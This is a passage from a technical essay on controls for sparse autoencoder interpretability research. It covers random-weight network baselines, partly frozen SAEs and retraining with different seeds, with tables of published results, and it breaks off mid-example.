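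Their automated scores, however, had a higher median for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Some of the shuffled network's latents fired on single tokens and were very easy to describe, while the rest were about as hard to describe as ordinary neurons. Among latents that fired on several tokens, the trained network's scored higher. Human ratings also favored the trained network, partly because the rater considered which next tokens each latent promoted, and those are arbitrary in a shuffled network. The two studies therefore agree about automated scores, and the 2023 conclusion rested on other evidence.

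The difference is much larger in board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on layer 6 of two small transformers, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. The input lists only the moves, so the network has to compute the position from them. The team compared latents with properties of the true position. Chess has 768 such properties, for example "there is a knight on f3".

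They used two scores, both based on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a classifier for catching every case of a property without false alarms. Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages their F1 scores. Reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property, then uses those latents to rebuild the board in 1,000 new games. The best results were:

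| Score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained weights | Linear probe, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These scores separate the networks because they measure whether latents track something specific that the input doesn't state. To represent a knight on f3, a network must combine many moves, and random weights haven't been trained to do so. A latent that fires on the token "Nf3" would score well on auto-interpretability but badly here, since the knight may have moved away or been captured later. Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. If they had graded only how easy the latents were to describe, their random networks might have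 looked much better.

The gap may not be the same size in language models. According to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), an Othello model used far more features at once than language models do, especially in its middle layers, and the number grew as the board filled up. Language also has no equivalent of the complete board state, so researchers have to choose which concepts to test.

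More recent work suggests that several other measures can tell trained language models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a network's own dimensions, without an SAE. The random versions of three models scored well above the chance level of 0.5, but below the trained versions:

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Features found with random weights |
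|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The last column counts features that scored at least 0.75. The random networks' lead over chance was 36% to 52% as large as the trained networks' lead. The paper attributes the random networks' lead to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projections, which fits the toy model of Heap and colleagues. An unsupervised search found only one feature in the random networks, and it grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The experiment used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much these scores vary between random networks.

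*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures leverage dispersion, a kind of unevenness in the geometry of an SAE's dictionary. Training a TopK SAE might create this unevenness on any input, and a comparison with Gaussian noise can't rule that out because the noise never goes through SAE training. So the paper compares two published sets of SAEs trained with the same recipe, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialized copy. With random weights, leverage dispersion stayed within 0.7% of its floor at all ten layers, while the trained model exceeded it at every layer. This is good evidence that the unevenness doesn't come from the SAE, but it comes from one pair of models and doesn't identify which latents reflect learning.

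Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2. SAEs on the random network could still get high scores for their descriptions, but only a small share of their latents reappeared under nearly every seed, compared with a large share on the trained network.

### Random encoders as baselines for probes

*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), which used probes to study networks that turn a sentence into a vector, had already reported surprisingly good performance from an untrained one. This network was a BiLSTM, an older kind that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Its input came from pretrained word vectors, and multiplying these repeatedly by the same random matrix left a trace of each word's position.

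A task that seems to require understanding may therefore be solvable without it. In one test, a probe had to detect sentences in which the experimenters had swapped a word. People accepted "I didn't come here to reunite you", where "reunite" had replaced "undermine", as normal, but the probe on the untrained encoder correctly flagged it. The random network is unlikely to have understood the sentence better than people did, so the probe more plausibly relied on unusual word combinations.

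*No Training Required* (2019) found that random encoders did best on probing tasks that mostly depend on spotting certain words, such as identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Random transformers have the same advantage in SAE scoring, because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

Probing researchers also developed baselines that separate the possible sources of a result. For the language model ELMo, *What do you learn from context?* (2019) kept the lexical layer, which represents each word by itself, and replaced all weights above it with random matrices. The paper also tested probes given only the word representations, and probes given one or two neighboring tokens on each side as well. If a probe on the full model beats only the word-by-word baseline, nearby words may explain the difference, but if it also beats the neighboring-token baseline, the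 model probably contributes information from farther away. SAE studies rarely include such detailed baselines, but the same ones would help in interpreting a latent that seems to track a topic or a speaker's intent.

### How to run the control

Which weights to randomize depends on where the researcher claims the learning took place. If they claim that layer 12 combines words into a representation of harmful intent, the random network should keep the trained embeddings, because otherwise a difference between the networks could come from the embeddings alone. If they claim only that training created the structure somewhere in the network, the embeddings should be random too.

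Running the tool on both a fully random network and one with only trained embeddings can show where a probe's accuracy comes from. Suppose that a probe reaches 90% on the trained network, 85% with only the embeddings trained and 60% with everything random. Trained embeddings alone are then enough for 25 of the 30 points of improvement. This happens in practice. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that pretrained word embeddings accounted for much of the linguistic information in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

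The random weights should also be about as large as the trained ones. If random layers add much smaller outputs to the residual stream than trained layers do, even a deep layer's activations will be little more than the original token vectors, and single-token latents will be almost guaranteed. Step-0 weights have this weakness because their size may differ greatly from that of trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAE metrics for re-randomized networks were closer to the trained network's than those for the step-0 network, and suggest that weight size is the reason.

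Their method keeps the mean and variance of each matrix. Shuffling the entries, as in the 2023 experiment, keeps every individual value, including unusually large ones. The random matrices in the ELMo baseline were orthonormal, so multiplying by them doesn't change a vector's length. All three methods remove the learned arrangement of the weights, and a result that depends on which one the researcher picks needs an explanation.

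With the random network ready, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect activations from the random network on the same text, and train a new SAE on them with the same settings. The SAE from the trained network won't do, since its latents fit different activations.
2. Describe and score latents from both SAEs with the same models, prompts, text and number of examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows that these choices can shift auto-interpretability scores more than the choice of SAE architecture does.
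3. Run the noise control as well. If its latents also score well, there is something wrong with the scoring.
4. Record each latent's score, token entropy and firing frequency, and compare the full distributions.
5. To judge a single latent, compare it with latents from the random network that have similar entropy and frequency.
6. Repeat with new random weights as often as the budget allows.

The fourth step matters because different mixtures of latents can have the same average score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 latents in a trained network fire on single tokens and score 0.95, while the other 60 track broader concepts and score 0.80. In a random network, 80 single-token latents score 0.95 and 20 meaningless ones score 0.50. Both networks average 0.86, but the trained network's 60 broader-concept latents have no counterpart in the random one.

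Repetition takes the most compute, since reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. Heap and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour per variant for Pythia-70M and about 70 for Pythia-6.9B, so 19 random copies would take roughly 19 GPU-hours for the small model and 1,330 for the large one. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the variation between random copies on a small model and run only one or two copies of the large one.

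This control doesn't change how the tool is trained. A researcher who suspects the SAE is causing an artifact can randomize parts of the SAE instead, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### What a match with a random network means

If random networks reach the same score as trained ones, the score isn't evidence that training created anything. A paper that reports an average AUROC of 0.85 as evidence of learned concepts therefore has to show that random networks score lower. But a matching average doesn't show that the trained network learned nothing, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. When they examined more than the average, they found more abstract latents in the trained networks.

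A random network can even score higher than a trained one because training removes information. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, probes became less accurate at predicting sentence length as the encoder trained. The paper suggests that the encoder lost this superficial information as it captured deeper properties. A researcher who saw only the random encoder's higher score on sentence length might wrongly conclude that training had failed.

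Beating a random network doesn't show that the model uses what it learned. Ravichander and colleagues built synthetic tasks in which a property occurred at random and didn't help with the task, and found that models could still encode it well above chance. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that a network may not use an SAE feature even if people can describe it well.

A trained network may still use a latent that fails the control, because it may depend on token identity, which random networks also carry. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues ablated is a likely example. An SAE on a random network could easily contain a similar latent, so finding one is poor evidence of learning. But ablating the latent lowered the trained model's prediction for "s", which is evidence that the model uses it.

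## Fix parts of the tool at random values

This control fixes part of the SAE at random values and trains the rest as usual on the trained model. It is the reverse of running an SAE on an untrained network, where the tool trains normally but the model has learned nothing. If an SAE with random directions scores as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary SAE's score is no evidence that its training found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026, since revised) reports that SAEs with random parts match fully trained ones on the usual scores, but its detailed results support a weaker conclusion.

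### Known features in synthetic data

The team first tested whether a good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the ideal settings of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input from a small group of latents, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. For each true feature, the team looked for the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity.

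When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.8. The team suggests that TopK's stricter limit on active latents makes training less able to find other solutions.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 data point in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the large difference in recovery.

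The features the SAEs found were nearly all common, which helps explain how the SAEs could reconstruct the data while missing most features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so ignoring the rest adds little to an SAE's reconstruction error. Whether that counts as failure depends on the purpose, but someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behavior, could easily miss it.

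The features in this test also overlap an unusual amount. By a rough calculation, each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where that similarity is 0.15. They estimate that this is about as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Two-thirds of their features form trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

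SAEs do much better than chance on this benchmark. When Chanin trained 35 of them, the average similarity between decoder directions and matched true features was mostly between 0.56 and 0.79, while random directions would get roughly 0.15. But when each latent is used to detect its closest feature, the best SAEs reach an average F1 of only about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels reach 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The information is there by construction, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs.

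Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that better reconstruction can come without better features. A matching pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time and at each step adds the one that best fits what the earlier latents left unexplained. These SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, because they used accidental overlap between directions to improve reconstruction.

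The two teams disagree about which architecture works best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, though they didn't report results for TopK. When the *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* team ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. The teams used different training settings and averages, so neither ranking is safe to apply to SAEs in general. Both teams found that explained variance is a poor guide to how well an SAE recovers features.

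### Three partly random SAEs

On real language models, the *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* team compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction may turn during training, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder learns freely.
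- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. Training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

They trained these on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layers 12 and 19 and of Llama-3-8B at layer 16, using 500 million tokens of web text and 32 latents per activation entry.

The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL test. The experimenter takes the SAE's latents for a token such as "Paris", replaces some of them with values from "Tokyo", and puts the decoded result back into the model. A trained mask determines which latents to replace. After a good edit, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

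These results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token. Each number is a mean over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
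| Frozen decoder, data-matched directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, data-matched directions | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

Uniform random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Data-matched random directions come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations, so they point more often where activations vary most and already contain some information about the model.

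In the auto-interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described and scored 200 latents from each SAE on a balanced set of passages, where guessing would give 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline did so on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder with data-matched directions, which did much worse than the trained SAE at editing. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Taking the best baseline for each score is a fair way to test whether at least one random constraint is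 harmless for that score, but it makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

The results at the other two sites, again for BatchTopK SAEs and with uniform starting directions, look closer:

| SAE | Gemma layer 19: variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing | Llama layer 16: variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
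| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.404 | 0.709 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.486 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The editing scores here provide little evidence about the baselines. An edit that had no effect would score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the target fact but leave all the others alone. The trained SAEs scored barely higher than that, so a baseline could nearly match them with edits that had no effect.

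The team made 30 comparisons per score between a trained SAE and a baseline, across all sites and both main architectures, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for editing. One of the baselines was a failed training run that explained no variance. With only three seeds per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

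### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The claim that baselines match trained SAEs relies heavily on the soft-frozen decoder. Shi and colleagues describe its directions as barely moving from their random start, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Write r for the starting direction, with length 1. A decoder direction at the limit is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any direction perpendicular to r. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a random r is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Training can therefore point u almost exactly at the feature, which gives d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

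The team argues that soft-frozen latents can't represent real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions, so no latent is likely to point within 37 degrees of the feature. But the calculation doesn't show whether many latents point partly at features, and a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance.

Under a tighter minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows turns of up to 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.691 and the editing score was 0.681. Allowing these small turns closed 62% of the gap between the fully frozen decoder and the trained SAE in explained variance, and 75% of the gap in editing. In single-latent probing, however, the fully frozen decoder scored slightly higher than every soft-frozen one.

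These numbers fit two explanations. The team's hypothesis is "lazy training", in which an SAE reconstructs well by slightly adjusting random directions, without ever discovering the model's features. Alternatively, the SAE could be learning the features through those small adjustments. To test this, one could subtract each direction's random starting value and check whether what remains points the same way as latents in an ordinary SAE.

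The evidence for lazy training comes from early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. After 10%, similarities to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The team doesn't report where the directions ended up. If they stayed near 0.8, the soft-frozen limit would hardly constrain an ordinary SAE, so similar editing scores would be expected. The similar scores are more interesting if the directions moved much further, because the limit would then have been a real constraint.

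### Some scores ignore the decoder

Freezing the decoder is a poor test of a score that doesn't depend on the decoder. Chanin showed this with degraded copies of a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one copy, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Another copy had random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

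| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the decoder useless for editing but had no effect on probing or auto-interpretability, because both depend only on when latents fire. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the frozen and soft-frozen decoders were paired with encoders that trained freely. Their readable latents therefore show that an encoder can learn readable firing patterns even when the decoder is stuck with random directions, not that random latents are readable. The frozen encoder is the right baseline for probing and auto-interpretability, and it was clearly worse on both.

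The random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is also well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. It therefore makes more sense to compare an SAE's score with the random SAE's score than with 0.5. The frozen encoder's score with five latents, 0.731, is close to that of Chanin's random SAE, and the trained SAE's 0.849 is well above it. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different dictionaries and datasets.

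Small gaps are hard to interpret in either direction. Chanin reran the benchmarks on one SAE with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent, slightly more than the headline gap of 0.03, and 0.012 for probing with five latents.

SAEs with similar probing scores can also differ greatly in quality. On the synthetic benchmark, probing scores tended to rise with the share of true structure an SAE had recovered. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE could detect single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the share they had recovered varied widely.

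### A test that separates trained and frozen dictionaries

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had tried a frozen decoder and got a different result. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved and the three things they track: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

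They tested whether changing a few latents could change one of these properties. Take the activation a for one sentence and the activation a′ for a sentence that differs only in, say, the indirect object. The experimenter may remove some latents that are active in the first sentence (a set R) and add some that are active in the second (a set A), up to k latents in all. The aim is to make

‖a − (sum of contributions from R) + (sum of contributions from A) − a′‖

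as small as possible. A greedy search picks the latents, and the experimenter then runs the model with the edited activation. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same word as it does when a′ replaces a completely.

The limit k makes this a test of the dictionary. Any activation is a sum of enough random directions, so without a limit a random dictionary could turn a into a′ by changing nearly everything. For the same reason, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. RAVEL's mask can change any number of latents, which may be why random dictionaries can do fairly well there.

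To see what was possible, the team built a dictionary from labels. For each value of a property, such as "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Swapping one of these directions for another gave the same prediction as the full replacement more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on sentences of this kind were less precise. With up to six changes, the team could use them to control the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object.

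SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen random decoders did much worse than the ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the ordinary SAEs had learned useful directions. But the frozen ones did about as well as SAEs trained normally on general web text, which often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. Someone who downloads a general-purpose SAE to study a narrow task is using an SAE of this kind. The comparison favors the frozen SAEs in one way, since their encoders had trained on the task itself. Makelov and colleagues also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better general-purpose SAEs might have beaten the frozen ones.

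### A dictionary without training

*The Signs Were Always There* compares SAEs with a dictionary built, without further training, from the model's unembedding matrix. This matrix turns the model's final vector into predictions and has one row for each token. The method keeps only the sign of each entry, groups tokens whose rows have similar signs, and treats the signs that a group shares as a concept. It measures how strongly an activation expresses the concept by counting how many of those signs the activation matches.

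The paper compared a dictionary of 16,000 of these concepts with published SAEs for Gemma 3-4B that had about as many latents, using four text classification datasets. At layer 25, the SAE was more accurate when the probe could use only one feature (0.891 against the dictionary's 0.837). The gap was smaller with five features (0.940 against 0.921), and there was no clear difference with 50 (0.944 against 0.946). With 50 features, the dictionary also matched the SAEs at layers 19 and 32, but it was 0.032 behind at layer 5. The paper used one dictionary for all layers but a separate SAE for each.

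Parity with 50 features is fairly weak evidence, because most dictionaries do well when a probe can use many features. The SAE's advantage with one feature is expected, since sparsity encourages it to put a concept into a single latent. Still, at layer 19 the two scored about the same even with one feature (0.795 against 0.797), so a researcher who wants to classify text at that layer gains little from training an SAE.

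This dictionary takes its sign patterns from weights the model learned, whereas a frozen decoder is random. The method found almost nothing in networks with random weights, so when the dictionary scores as well as an SAE, the explanation can't be that the score rewards noise. The likely reason is that the model's own dimensions already hold the information in an accessible form, and the SAE adds little.

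### What a frozen baseline can judge

Every SAE in a frozen-baseline comparison uses activations from the same trained model, so any structure in the model is available to both the random dictionary and the trained one. Equal scores therefore can't show that the structure is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent in a trained SAE predicts refusals with 90% accuracy, and the best latent in a frozen-encoder SAE gets 88%. These results give the researcher no good reason to say that SAE training discovered a refusal feature, but they do show that the activations contain information about refusal, since even a random direction can predict it.

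This control tests both the score and the dictionary. If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, either the score fails to detect what training added or training added nothing that matters for this task. A second score can help distinguish these cases. For example, Chanin's shuffled SAE did well on probing, but the editing test showed that its decoder was useless.

The baseline should suit the claim. Claims about when a latent fires need a frozen encoder, and claims about what its direction does need a frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder is useful for studying how far directions have to move, but it has learned too much to serve as the null model. The baselines should have the same data, dictionary size and number of active latents as the trained SAE, and researchers should report each baseline's scores separately. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also recommends several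 seeds and a separate verdict for each score. At about 12 GPU-hours per SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three seeds each of a trained SAE and three baselines would take about 144 GPU-hours. Shuffling a trained SAE's decoder needs no training, so it makes sense to do that first to see which scores depend on the decoder.

If the trained SAE scores clearly higher than the frozen one, training has improved that score. The dictionary may still be wrong in other ways, as with matching pursuit SAEs, which reconstruct well by exploiting overlap. If the trained SAE doesn't score clearly higher, training a frozen-encoder SAE on an untrained network can show where the score comes from. A much lower score on the untrained network would mean that the model learned the information that the random latents detect. A similar score would suggest that it comes from the input text or the architecture.

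## Retrain the tool with different random seeds

Random decoders do surprisingly well on some scores, so many different dictionaries must be able to get those scores. Ordinary SAE training also starts from random values, and the final dictionary may depend on them. Researchers therefore test whether a finding is reproducible by retraining the SAE with a new random seed, keeping everything else the same, and checking which latents reappear.

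### Matching latents between runs

A seed can control the SAE's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. Most studies change only the initial weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but they warn that sharing the data order probably makes latents easier to match across runs. A researcher who wants to know whether a latent would reappear in a fresh training run should change both.

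It also helps to check that the runs really had different starting points. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind told them it had initialized every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. They suspect this is why another team was able to match latents between neighboring layers. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs with a new seed and data order, and over 99.5% of latents had their closest match at the same position in the new dictionary. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would almost never happen with independent random starts. Both runs presumably began from the same dictionary, and if so, the result doesn't show whether an SAE trained from scratch would find the same latents.

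Because the order is arbitrary, researchers have to match latents before they can compare them. The simplest way is to match each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. Several latents can then share a match, which the Hungarian algorithm avoids by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the sets of matched latents were about 98% the same, so the choice seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

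Most of these studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The best match among 16,384 random candidates would typically be about 0.15. Directions in real dictionaries tend to lie where activations vary most, which makes chance matches closer. But even if all the directions lay in the same 50 dimensions, the best random match would be only about 0.5. Lim and colleagues also randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which kept its internal geometry but destroyed any correspondence with the other, and no pair reached 0.7.

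So latents don't reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by luck, but 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same. Two latents can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other.

### How many seeds

A latent's reappearance rate is the share of other runs that contain a match for it. If its true rate is p and the researcher compares it with N other runs, the estimate has a standard error of

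√(p(1 − p)/N)

which is largest at p = 0.5. With 5 comparison runs it can be as large as 0.22, and with 95 it is at most about 0.05. A latent that reappears in all five of five runs could easily have a true rate of only 0.55, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five runs are enough to separate latents that nearly always return from those that hardly ever do, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.7 from one of 0.95.

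Estimating the overall share of latents that two runs have in common takes fewer runs, because the estimate averages over thousands of latents. But pairs of runs aren't independent. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, and each SAE belongs to eight of them, so treating the pairs as 36 separate experiments makes the result look too certain. Researchers also usually compare all pairs on the same documents, a related problem that Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) handle in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Their confidence intervals treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they account for the choice of documents but not the choice of seeds.

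Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and fitted a classifier to six easily computed statistics for each latent. The classifier separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single statistic was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared across seeds more often, the opposite of what the team had expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance (0.41) until the team rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the AUROC to 0.77. The classifier could help a researcher decide which latents to check first, but fitting it still requires training several SAEs.

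### How much of a dictionary comes back

In early work, Braun, Taylor and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar latents on GPT-2 under different seeds (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024).

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. Two SAEs trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, the share was 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. Its matching latent in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses latents that people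 would find meaningful.

They also found that SAEs shared fewer latents across seeds when they had larger dictionaries or more active latents, and more with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion and ranked the architectures in the opposite order. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average matched cosine of 0.80, and their ReLU SAEs scored lower, partly because many of the ReLU latents rarely fired. The two studies used different measures, parts of the model and dictionary sizes, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each architecture its most consistent results. Any of these might explain the disagreement. Agreement in their TopK SAEs also varied with how often the latents fired, with an average cosine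 of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

Two studies used TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M and got very different results. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that fewer than 10% had a match above 0.7. The second study's dictionary was twice as large, and training length may matter too. Among the latents that Lim's team could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. The percentage of stable latents therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model, and is hard to interpret without knowing the recipe.

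### Stable and unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. Only the initial weights differed. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of this SAE's latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

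Unstable latents tended to have descriptions about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable latents more often responded to phrases, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones.

The team then tested how much each kind of latent contributes. They zeroed either N randomly chosen stable latents or 4N unstable ones, using more unstable latents because these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). They then measured the SAE's explained variance and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with the reconstruction in place. Removing the 4N unstable latents had little effect on either measure, while removing the N stable ones did much more damage.

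This is good evidence that the average unstable latent matters little for ordinary text. It doesn't justify ignoring any particular unstable latent, because the test removed latents in random groups, and removing one that represents something rare would hardly change the average prediction.

Individual unstable latents don't reappear from run to run, but they seem to come from the same part of activation space each time. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE also captured the unstable latents in other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

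### Different latents for the same plane

Suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle in a plane of activation space. One SAE learns three latents for hue, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so no pair has a cosine similarity above 0.5, and a researcher using the 0.7 threshold would conclude that none of the latents replicated.

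Yet both SAEs can represent every point in the plane with at most two active latents. Write d with an angle for the direction of length 1 at that angle. Then

d₆₀ = d₀ + d₁₂₀

d₀ = d₆₀ + d₃₀₀

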